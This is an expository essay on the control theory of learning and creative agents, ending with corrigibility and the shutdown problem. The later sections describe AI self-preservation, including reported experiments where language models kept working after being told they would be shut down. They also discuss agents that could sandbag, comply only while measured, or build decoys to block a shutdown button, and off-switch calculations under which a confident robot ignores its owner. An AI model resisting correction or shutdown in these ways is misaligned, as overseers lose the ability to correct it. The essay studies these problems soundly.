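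Such self-knowledge makes a controller's job easier. A developer who takes over a model with an unknown history can ask about its habits before designing any tests. The answers are evidence only to the extent that the agent has no reason to mislead. Nobody had trained the models in these experiments to hide their habits, and an agent with something to hide could use the same self-knowledge to lie more convincingly. The developer can still check the answers against what the model does, and would learn something useful from finding a false one.

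Some self-reports don't depend on introspection. Ismael points out that there are questions to which any answer will be correct, such as "What is the answer to this question that you are about to display?" A promise works in much the same way. If a driver who keeps her word tells the dispatcher that she will take the bridge, saying so makes it true. He can then plan the afternoon without a model of her preferences or the traffic, as long as he knows that she keeps her word.

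## Agents that learn and change

A dispatcher who plans around a driver's word is relying on a habit, and habits change. Adaptation makes any model of an agent go out of date, partly because of the control itself. Suppose a company finds that a weekly bonus raises its drivers' punctuality from 80% to 90%. A year later the drivers think of the bonus as part of their wages, and punctuality is back at 80%. The company's model was accurate at first, and acting on it made it wrong. (Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, and Goodhart's law is a close relative.)

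The company can measure again and update its model. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the drivers change and how measuring affects them.

### Experimenting on an agent while steering it

Every input to a poorly understood system both moves the system and reveals something about how it responds. The best input for one purpose is often bad for the other. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this problem in 1960 and called it dual control.

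Suppose a driver delivers 60 parcels a day on a bonus of £10, and the company wants 70. Perhaps she would deliver 50 with no bonus and one more for each pound, so the right bonus is £20. Or perhaps she would deliver 40 with no bonus and two more for each pound, so £15 is enough. The company could pay £10 for years without finding out which is true, because both theories predict 60. It has to try a different bonus. At £12, the theories predict 62 and 64. If her daily total varies at random by about 5, the company needs 25 days to get two standard errors between those predictions. At £20, they predict 70 and 80, and a single day gives the same separation, but the company may pay for ten deliveries it didn't want.

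Many controllers ignore this trade-off and act as if their best current estimate were true, so they learn only by accident. A merely cautious controller can do worse. When its estimates are uncertain, it makes only small changes and learns little from them, so the estimates stay uncertain. Feldbaum's ideal controller weighs how much each experiment would worsen control against the value of the information it would provide. Engineers can calculate that ideal only in very simple cases, because the controller has to plan for everything it might later learn.

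Experiments on an agent that learns have to continue indefinitely, because old results lose their value. The agent also learns from the experiments. If the driver notices that her bonus goes up after slow weeks, she has a reason to be slow.

### Controllers that adapt

Engineers have long built controllers that update themselves. An aircraft responds differently to its rudder at different speeds and altitudes, so an autopilot with fixed settings may suit one flight condition and not another. In one common form of adaptive control, the designer specifies how the machine should respond, and the controller keeps adjusting its settings to bring the actual response closer to the specified one.

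By about 1980 several groups had proved that controllers like this were stable, assuming that the designer knew how many variables the machine could have. In 1985 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein simulated a case where this assumption was false. The controller's designer had modelled the machine's one slow variable but left out some fast, well-damped behaviour. The adaptive controllers became unstable under small, persistent disturbances.

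The earlier example of a delayed measurement shows how this can happen. When the measurement is one step old, a controller that subtracts a quarter of the error settles down, but one that subtracts more than the whole error produces growing swings. Suppose the controller also raises that fraction whenever some error remains. If a slight disturbance keeps the error from reaching zero, the fraction rises slowly, perhaps for a long time with no visible harm, until it passes 1 and the swings start to grow.

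Engineers responded by limiting when and how far controllers adapt. Some controllers stop adapting when the error is small enough to be noise, and others cap their settings or let them drift back towards safe values. These remedies work well in machines where the behaviour left out of the model is fast and small, but they are harder to apply to an agent that can change in ways nobody has bounded.

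### Retraining on the results of a forecast

Banks and other organisations that predict people's behaviour face a similar loop. If a bank thinks that an applicant is likely to default, it charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Organisations usually deal with the resulting changes in their data by retraining their models, and the paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

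A fuel shortage gives a simple case. Suppose that 10,000 motorists will fill their tanks today whatever they hear, and that each 1,000 in the official forecast frightens *k* thousand more into joining them. If the forecast is *x* thousand, the actual number is

$$10 + k\,x$$

Each day the forecaster corrects the forecast by announcing the previous day's number, so *x* becomes 10 + *kx*. With *k* = 0.5 and a first forecast of 10, the forecasts run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and approach 20, the only forecast that comes true. With *k* = 1.2, the same sensible correction produces forecasts of 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, which keep growing until there are no more cars to fill.

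Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (the penalty for errors), and β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. For squared error the right-hand side is 1, so the motorists' *k* has to be below 1. If ε reaches the limit, retraining can fail to converge. If the loss has no minimum curvature, retraining can fail even when the data respond very weakly to the model.

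A stable model does not always have the smallest errors. The dispatcher, for example, could lower his penalty by exaggerating his forecast. A bank with the same incentive might overstate a high default rate and so push some borrowers into default. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the model with the smallest errors are close together when people respond weakly to the forecasts.

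Later work has relaxed the conditions. A survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes convergence results for several organisations retraining at once, and for generative models that train partly on their own output, as long as the share of generated data is small enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) makes no assumptions about how people respond. It shows that any algorithm that minimises regret (its shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) leads to a form of stability, even where no single stable model exists.

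However, the original framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, as if people reacted to the current forecast without remembering earlier ones. A borrower who has learned how to make her application look good still knows how after the bank retrains its model, and motorists who have been through one false alarm may ignore the next. For agents with memory, *k* changes, so a stable loop may become unstable.

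### Agents that revise their own rules

Software agents can now change far more than a few settings while running. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, rank such agents by how much of their own control system they have authority to change. They call this authority "agency" and distinguish it from autonomy. A thermostat is autonomous because it works without help, but it has no agency in their sense. Each level of agency includes the powers of the levels below it.

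| Level | What the agent can change while running | What helps to guarantee stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it follows fixed rules | A stable rule |
| 2 | Its memory and settings | Changing the settings slowly |
| 3 | Which ready-made strategy or tool it uses | Waiting long enough between switches |
| 4 | How its components are connected | Rearranging them rarely |
| 5 | Its objectives and overall design | Revising them slowly |

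Level 3 brings the least obvious danger. Two strategies can each be stable alone but unstable when an agent alternates between them. In a system that Eslami and Yu simulated, deviations decay at a rate of at least 0.609 per second under either strategy, but each switch can multiply the measure of deviation by up to 2.2. Offsetting that increase takes about 1.3 seconds of decay, so the system remains stable if the average time between switches is longer than this. The simulated system became unstable close to that threshold. An agent that always picks whichever strategy looks best may switch much too often. One remedy is to let it switch only when the alternative looks better by a clear margin.

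The other powers use up the same 0.609. If adapting the settings costs 0.4, only 0.209 remains, and the agent has to wait about 3.8 seconds between switches. Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget. With adaptation, delay and switching all present, what is left over in one of their simulations is

$$0.609 - 0.120 - 0.075 - 0.197 = 0.217$$

The result was positive, and the system settled. In another simulation, the agent adapted much faster, switched ten times as often and acted on older information. The budget was −4.662, and the system diverged.

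Staying within the budget guarantees that an agent is stable, but an agent that exceeds it may also be stable. The second simulation exceeded the budget by so much that it doesn't show how conservative the budget is. Eslami and Yu also concede that these quantities may be difficult to estimate for an agent built on a large language model.

The terms in the budget concern how fast and how often an agent changes, not how intelligent it is. A brilliant agent that revises its strategy once a week could satisfy the condition more easily than a stupid one that does so every second. At level 5, however, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's objectives settle down, and the agent could settle on one that its designers dislike. To prevent this, Eslami and Yu require every new objective to come from a set that the designers have already approved, which brings back the problem of listing in advance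 what is safe.

### Steering an agent through what it learns

Learning also gives controllers one of their best ways to influence an agent. Bonuses, training and punishment work only on agents that respond to experience, and the more predictably an agent learns, the more a controller can shape its behaviour by choosing its experiences.

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested this on people. In one experiment, volunteers repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. Before each choice, a program determined which squares would give a reward. It was designed to make people prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* had set researchers the same kind of task as a competition, to test whether models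 of choice were accurate enough to engineer behaviour.

Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using data from 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. They then trained a second program to steer the network's simulated choices. Finally, they tested this program on 157 new people, using the network to track each person's choices so that the program could estimate what that person would do next. On average, people chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated people had chosen it 76.4% of the time.

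The program seems to have relied mostly on timing. It tended to put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. It could not have influenced the choices of someone who tossed a coin every time, because the rewards would not have affected the coin. The program needed a good prediction of how people respond to wins and losses, but it did not need a theory of the brain.

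This is closer to influence than to control as Dennett defines it. The program made one choice more likely but couldn't dictate any particular choice. The game also had low stakes, and the program controlled every reward. Still, the people probably didn't know that anyone was steering them. In another game, Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to produce a fair division instead of an unfair one.

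Theory gives firmer guarantees about learning algorithms. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a controller who plays the same game many times against a no-regret learner, meaning one whose average regret shrinks towards zero. The game's Stackelberg value is the most she could get by announcing a strategy in advance and letting a rational opponent respond. Under mild assumptions, she can get at least nearly this much per round from any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm it uses. She keeps playing a strategy to which the action she wants is the best response, and the learner has to find that action or accumulate regret.

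The controller can sometimes do better against many common algorithms by changing her behaviour partway through. The game below is adapted slightly from theirs, and the first number in each cell is the controller's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The controller wants the learner to choose Right while she plays Bottom. But if she announces that she will play Bottom more than half the time, a rational opponent chooses Middle and she loses 2. The Stackelberg value is 0.

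Now suppose the learner mostly chooses whichever action would have earned the most so far, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The controller plays Top for the first 500. Left earns the learner a little each round, so the learner chooses it, and by round 500 the totals for Left, Middle and Right are 50, −500 and 0. The controller then switches to Bottom. After about 50 rounds, Left's total falls below Right's, and the learner switches to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total starts at −500 and catches up only at the end. The controller therefore collects 2 in each of about 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round over the whole game.

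The learner finishes with a total of about 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned it more, so it meets its own standard. It fails a stricter standard, known as no-swap-regret, which is applied separately to the rounds in which it chose each action. In the rounds in which it chose Right, Middle would have earned it 450 more. Deng and colleagues prove that a controller can't beat the Stackelberg value against learners that meet the stricter standard. Better learning therefore protects an agent from the trick, but the controller can still get the Stackelberg value from it. As *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out, that is at least as much as she could get in any equilibrium against another rational player.

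Deng and colleagues describe the trick as a control problem in the engineering sense. The learner's state is its list of running totals, each of the controller's choices changes that state, and the learner's next action depends on which total is largest. Finding the best sequence of choices is difficult, and they leave open how to compute it. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) also notes that good strategies can take a lot of computation to find, even for a controller who has advice about the learner's algorithm. Adding agents weakens the guarantee. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the controller gets less than the Stackelberg value.

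### Selection as a rival to control

Learning changes an individual agent, while selection changes a population by copying some members more than others. Some writers on AI risk argue that selection will eventually defeat any controller. Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, says that controlling a general AI in practice means detecting, modelling and comparing its effects internally, then correcting them in the outside world.

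The argument's supporters, writing in forum posts, contrast this loop with evolution. A controller has a limited number of sensors and limited computing power, so it can track only a tiny part of what a complex machine does to its surroundings. Selection can act on any physical effect that makes a component more likely to survive or be copied, including effects that nobody measures. Components with such effects therefore become more common, whatever the controller was built to achieve. Over a long enough time, self-sustaining machinery would change the Earth to suit its own needs, which differ from those of human bodies.

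A critic in the same discussions replied that what an intelligent system can manage depends on the system and the world, and that it is easy to describe toy worlds in which the supposed impossibility is false. Another reader thought its supporters had asserted the claim about selection without proving it. The answer was that critics should first show that the selective forces are simple enough to model, which shifts the burden of proof but leaves the claim unproved.

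Selection can surely act on effects that a controller can't track, but she doesn't have to track them all if she can interfere with the copying. Suppose a variant component copies itself 10% faster than the rest. Starting from one in a million, it would make up half the population after about 145 generations. If an inspector finds and destroys only a fifth of the variants in each generation, their relative growth factor falls from 1.1 to 0.88 and they die out, even though she never learns what their side effects were.

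Her success depends on recognising variants. This is fairly easy with software, because she can compare each copy with the original, bit by bit. Supporters of the argument reply that two identical programs may still have different physical effects when they run on different hardware in different places. If some variants escape inspection, they keep their 10% advantage and spread while she destroys the others, much as drug-resistant bacteria and tumour cells survive treatment.

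Ellen takes "long term" to mean more than a thousand years in practice, and "safety" to mean that conditions on Earth stay within the range people need to survive. Even a proof of the argument would therefore not show how well people could control a particular learning agent over the next ten years.

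## Agents that produce something new

An inspector can find altered copies of a program by comparing them with the original, but something nobody has made before has no original. Suppose a restaurant pays a cook to invent a new dish every week. A list of permitted or forbidden dishes will not help the owner much, because it cannot include a dish that nobody has thought of.

The owner can do better with a rule about ingredients. If she approves 50 ingredients, leaving out peanuts, and each dish uses five, the cook has 2,118,760 peanut-free combinations to choose from. She then controls something about every future dish without foreseeing any of them. But her rule covers only the dangers she knew about. Red kidney beans are safe when boiled but poisonous when raw, so if she approved them, a new salad containing raw beans would obey the rule and could still make people ill.

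### Novelty depends on the observer

Researchers call a system open-ended if it goes on producing new things without running out. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this precise by adding an observer, who watches the outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number *T* after seeing the first *t* outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

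- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later output *T*′ that is harder to predict, so ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability:** seeing more outputs always helps, so ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned how often each shade appears, later pictures are no harder to predict than the next one. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the second condition, because the earlier kinds contain no information about the next.

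Even a system that is easy to control can be open-ended by this definition. Suppose a boat drifts one metre east or west at random each minute, and an observer's error is the square of the distance between her guess and the boat. Her best guess is always the place where she last saw it. If that was at minute 0, her expected error is 10 for minute 10 and 20 for minute 20, so the boat is novel. If she looks again at minute 6, her expected error for minute 10 falls to 4, so the boat is also learnable. It is therefore open-ended, yet anyone with an oar could keep it within a metre of its place by pushing it back every minute. The boat is easy to control because its controller, unlike the restaurant owner, knows in advance every kind of thing it can do.

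The same outputs can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both novel and learnable, but a mouse couldn't learn anything from them, and an alien who knew everything about flight would find nothing new in them. The game of Go is a more realistic example. The moves of DeepMind's Go programs surprised strong players, who improved by studying them. An average player eventually finds the programs' style too strange to learn from, and someone who already knew the perfect strategy would never be surprised.

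For control, the observer who matters is the controller. If a system's outputs are novel and learnable to her, she can learn to understand each one, but her rules will always lag behind. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes this as trading control for creativity, because guidance that worked earlier may stop working and people have to keep updating it. If the outputs become too complex for her to learn from, she can't update her rules sensibly. Hughes and colleagues point out that the system is then no longer open-ended for her, so anyone who wants open-endedness for human observers also has a reason to keep the outputs understandable.

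Even a closely studied system can have weaknesses that nobody has noticed. Researchers used an adversarial search to find strategies that beat strong Go programs, and some of these strategies were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues conclude that novelty and learnability don't guarantee that a system has explored every part of a problem. A controller might have watched thousands of ordinary games without noticing the weakness.

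In 2024, Hughes and colleagues argued that language models were not open-ended, because developers typically trained them on fixed datasets. An observer who learned everything in the data would eventually stop being surprised by a model's output, though a person with an ordinary memory might never reach that point. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that retraining on new data, or an external check on the model's ideas, could change this. Their argument is therefore weak when applied to an agent that tests its own ideas and learns from the results.

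### Evolution that nobody can compute in advance

A stronger claim is that no method can predict some kinds of novelty. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) models an evolving system as a deterministic program that passes through an endless series of different states. In this model, a state is adapted if a short program can compute a description of the environment from it. For example, an organism's state would be adapted if a few simple rules could turn its genetic code into the location of its food.

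They first define open-ended evolution as growth in complexity without limit. By some measures of complexity, a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on would qualify, so they also define a strong version, in which complexity must never fall back very far. They use three measures of complexity, all of which give low scores to both random strings, such as a page of coin tosses, and very regular ones.

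Their main theorem concerns systems that keep becoming adapted to a changing environment. If the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can compute when they will occur. Any algorithm can find only a finite number of them, even with a complete description of the system, its starting state and its environment.

To see why, suppose an algorithm could calculate the time of the hundredth adapted state, the thousandth, and so on. The algorithm, the system's rules and a state's number in the sequence would then give a short description of any adapted state. The algorithm and the rules stay the same length however far the sequence goes, so any further structure must come from the number. But infinitely many numbers are random strings of digits with almost no structure. Infinitely many adapted states would therefore have hardly more structure than the algorithm and the rules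 supply, and their complexity would keep falling back, which strong open-ended evolution rules out.

This is related to the halting problem, and it has similar limits as an argument about control. Like Turing's proof, it assumes a system with infinitely many possible states. It covers three measures of complexity, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to others. Their only example of strong open-ended evolution can't run on a computer, because each step requires solving the halting problem. They suggest that the biosphere may nevertheless work in a similar way, so that people can see when a species has failed to adapt but can't know whether it will keep adapting.

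The theorem also leaves a lot that a controller can do. The systems it covers are deterministic, so she can run a copy and look at the state at any given time, but she can't calculate when the well-adapted states will come. If she only wants organisms to stay inside a tank, she may be able to prove that they can't get out, even if she doesn't know when any of them will become adapted, or to what.

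### New outputs with chosen properties

A sentence can be entirely new and still be formal. An editor who asks for a formal letter doesn't know what words she will get, but she can check the tone and send the letter back if it is wrong. She controls that one property and leaves the rest to the writer. Because her goal is coarse, the requisite variety is small, however many letters are possible.

Control of this kind works only for properties that the controller has thought of and can recognise in something unfamiliar. A controller that checks only whether a letter is formal, for example, can miss a threat in it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) asks whether it is possible to control the creativity of open-ended systems productively and predictably. The outputs it considers include new neural network designs and new learning algorithms, whose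 important properties are much harder to check than tone.

Hughes and colleagues add that an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective for a designer to adjust, and that such systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design". They mention one approach in which people choose which outputs the system should develop further. They also think a complete solution would have to bring unexpected and possibly important outputs to the user's attention. That would help with the raw beans if the system could detect that they were important.

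### Dialogue as a control process

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use control theory to study how well people can control the properties of what a language model writes. The starting state is the text that opens a conversation. The controller's inputs are the user's later messages, and each reply from the model is a new state. A measuring program turns the reply into a number, such as its length in characters, or a category. The reachable set contains all the measurements that some series of messages could produce from a given opening.

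Cheng and colleagues treat the model as a sealed box and estimate this set by sampling. They divide a continuous scale into bands, draw requests at random and record which bands the replies fall into. Suppose there are 10 bands, and the aim is to find every band that comes up at least 5% of the time. The chance of missing any one of them in *m* independent samples is at most 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 10 × 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>. To keep that chance below 5%, the experimenter needs

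$$m \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/10)}{\ln(0.95)} \approx 103.3$$

which means 104 samples. In general, for *N* bands, a frequency threshold *p* and an acceptable chance of failure δ,

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

The calculation assumes nothing about how the model works. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Google's Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 replies as a stand-in for the model's true behaviour and repeating the estimate 200 times. About 40 samples were enough in that case, so the bound was higher than necessary, but not extremely so.

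A band that never appears in the samples is rare for the kind of request the experimenter drew, but it may still be possible. If only an unusually clever prompt would produce it, random requests will probably miss it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't apply to a different set of inputs.

In the experiments, a band belongs to the controllable set if the model can reach it from at least 90% of openings. To estimate this set, the experimenter samples many openings, estimates the reachable set for each, and keeps only the bands that appear in every reachable set. Each estimate has to be much more than 95% reliable, because 60 estimates with 95% reliability might all be right only about 5% of the time. With 10 bands and the thresholds that Cheng and colleagues used, 64 openings with 198 requests each, or 12,672 dialogues, are enough.

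### What the models could and couldn't do

In the main experiment, the user asked for a very short story with a given level of formality, from 0 to 100%. A separate neural network scored the story's formality. If the score missed the target, the user's next message gave both numbers, and this continued for up to five turns.

Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns. When the first request included five examples at different levels of formality, Gemma3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B could reach the whole range of formality by the fifth turn, but Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B could not.

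When asked for 25.65% formality in one dialogue, Qwen3-4B wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After the user said this was too informal, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. When asked for 96.31% in another, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. It replaced "at once" with "immediately", then with "without delay", and then went back to "at once", but never got below 99.6%. It tended to start from the example closest to the target and change a few words, so its stories weren't very new. The models often overshot the target instead of settling on it, even though the feedback was very clear.

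Success at one task poorly predicted success at another. The table shows how much of the requested range was in each model's controllable set, with five examples.

| Property requested | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Not all | All | All |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | Not all | All | Not all |

SmolLM3-3B usually produced an even or odd number as requested, but the property wasn't fully controllable because success depended too much on how the conversation began. A model can have a high average success rate and still fail in this way.

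Models that generate images were harder to control. Cheng and colleagues asked them for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind, such as cars, on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, produced more objects when asked for more, but was typically off by about 3.5 objects. The models also had trouble placing an object in a particular corner, and tended to put it in the centre.

The results for colour saturation show that a model can count as controllable and still be hard to control in practice. Two of the image models could produce every level of saturation, so Cheng and colleagues call them "theoretically controllable". But the level the models produced had almost no relation to the level requested, with correlations below 0.1. The models are like a shower tap that can produce every temperature but has meaningless markings, so the person using it has no good way of finding the right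 setting.

Cheng and colleagues also compared versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When the models were asked for a given level of formality without examples, the controllable set grew steadily with model size. Accuracy improved most among the smallest models and levelled off at about 4 billion parameters. Even the largest model missed the target by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always writing at exactly 0.5 would give the same average error, and choosing the formality at random would give 0.33. With five examples and five turns, Qwen3-4B had a typical error of 0.09. Good examples and feedback therefore seem to have mattered more than an extra 10 billion parameters.

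The models were small, and formality is a simple property that a program can score within a second. The controller also used only prompts. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) discusses other methods, such as editing a model's parameters or intervening in its internal activity, which might reach outputs that prompts can't. Cheng and colleagues designed their method to work with any of these kinds of input, but mainly tested prompting.

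The experiments also measured whether a user could get a property she wanted, but people worried about a generative agent usually want to know whether it will ever produce something they don't want. The same method could divide outputs into safe and unsafe, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, but a threshold of 5% would be far too high for that purpose. The formula requires about 3.7 million samples to find a kind of output that appears once in a million replies. Somebody must also be able to recognise the unsafe outputs, including kinds that nobody has seen before.

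Finally, none of the models had a reason to resist. Qwen3-4B failed to write a slightly less formal sentence because it was bad at the task, and the user could see that from the score. An agent that preferred a different output could fail in the same way on purpose, or comply only while the user was measuring.

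## Agents built to accept correction

An agent has no reason to fail on purpose if it wants its controller to succeed, so some researchers have tried to design agents that support control. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues call an agent that accepts correction corrigible. Such an agent tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it repairs the damage or at least reports it. It also makes sure that its programmers can still correct it after it has modified itself or built other agents.

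### Why goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

A robot can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. The same is true for many other goals, so Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that an agent may have several goals. If the robot also wants to respect its owner's wishes, it may let her switch it off, and the argument can't rule this out without assumptions about how the robot weighs the two goals. An agent whose actions were about to cause a catastrophe might have an especially strong reason to stop, because the catastrophe would also prevent it from achieving many of its goals.

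Another argument for expecting agents to avoid shutdown relies on counting the outcomes open to them. Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar situation can either shut down for good or carry on and settle in whichever of three other states it likes best. If each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite, it will choose shutdown only a quarter of the time. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a result of this kind for trained agents, assuming that an agent's training gives no information about what it values in situations it has never met. Thorstad objects that learning does carry over to new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal pets won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one.

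Krakovna and Kramar built on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this earlier work considers what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values, which tells us little about how the agent will behave. The objection seems right, since designers don't choose values at random. But it only removes one reason to expect resistance, and is not evidence that a particular agent will comply.

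In experiments, how often language models resist shutdown has depended heavily on how their instructions are worded. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, although a controller would still want a model to stop when its instructions are unclear.

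### Three theorems about shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems show why these requirements conflict.

By the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. The theorem assumes that interfering affects only the chance of a press and costs nothing. It also makes six assumptions about the agent:

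- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it prefers.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided among outcomes that it values equally.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't mind interfering with the button for its own sake.

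An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button. The second theorem shows that this will rarely be true of a useful agent if, for any two options, it either prefers one or values them equally. Suppose an agent wants to find as many facts as it can, and can find between 0 and 5 in either a short run or a long one. If it values a short run with 3 facts exactly as much as a long run with 2, it must prefer that short run to a long run with 1. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent about at most 6. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs, and a reason to interfere with the button whenever the button decides between the two runs in such a pair.

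The third theorem concerns how much the agent will sacrifice to interfere with its shutdown. An agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101. This theorem also assumes that the agent has complete and consistent preferences and cares only about when the shutdown comes and how well it does at each step. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. Designers want patience for any task that takes planning, so they can't easily avoid the problem by making agents short-sighted.

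Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he tells it to. A request can also be informative, because someone who urgently asks an agent to stop probably has a reason. The objection is a good one for an agent that cares what people want and trusts their judgement, but the theorems still apply to an agent that doesn't.

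Designers can also use the theorems to identify which assumptions their agents should violate. Designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when an unusually good opportunity arises.

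Thornley's other idea is an agent that doesn't compare runs of different lengths. As Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents to collect coins in a grid, where they could delay their own shutdown. The training rewarded agents for doing well in whatever time they had, and for choosing at random how long that would be. They learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that if a short run offers one coin and a long run offers a hundred, such an agent still chooses the short run half the time. A robot with the same indifference might not recharge its battery.

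### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what people want has a different reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants, but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

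Suppose a robot gardener thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants an old tree removed. Removing the tree is worth 10 to her if she does and −10 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot cuts the tree down without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and she always decides correctly, she will stop it whenever she doesn't want the tree removed, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does better by its own standards if it leaves her able to switch it off.

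Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is always the best option if the person decides perfectly and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The result depends on her pressing the switch for a reason. If the robot were switched off at random, as in a power cut, waiting would never be better than both acting and doing nothing.

Suppose the gardener is now 99% sure. Acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so it has almost nothing to gain by asking. If the owner makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, asking is worth only 9.4, and the robot does better by ignoring her. In general, if *p* is the probability that the action is good and *e* is her error rate, the two values are

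$$\text{acting: } 10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$$

$$\text{asking: } 10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$$

Asking is better than acting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, if she is wrong less often than the robot expects its own proposal to be wrong. A better-informed agent therefore has less reason to defer.

An agent can have good reason not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But people want an off switch most when the agent is confident and wrong, which is when an agent of this kind has the least reason to respect the switch.

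The robot has more reason to ask when a mistake would do more harm. If removing the tree by mistake meant a loss of 500 instead of 10, acting at 99% confidence would be worth 4.9, and asking the same error-prone owner would be worth about 9.2. The robot would ignore her only if it was at least about 99.9% sure.

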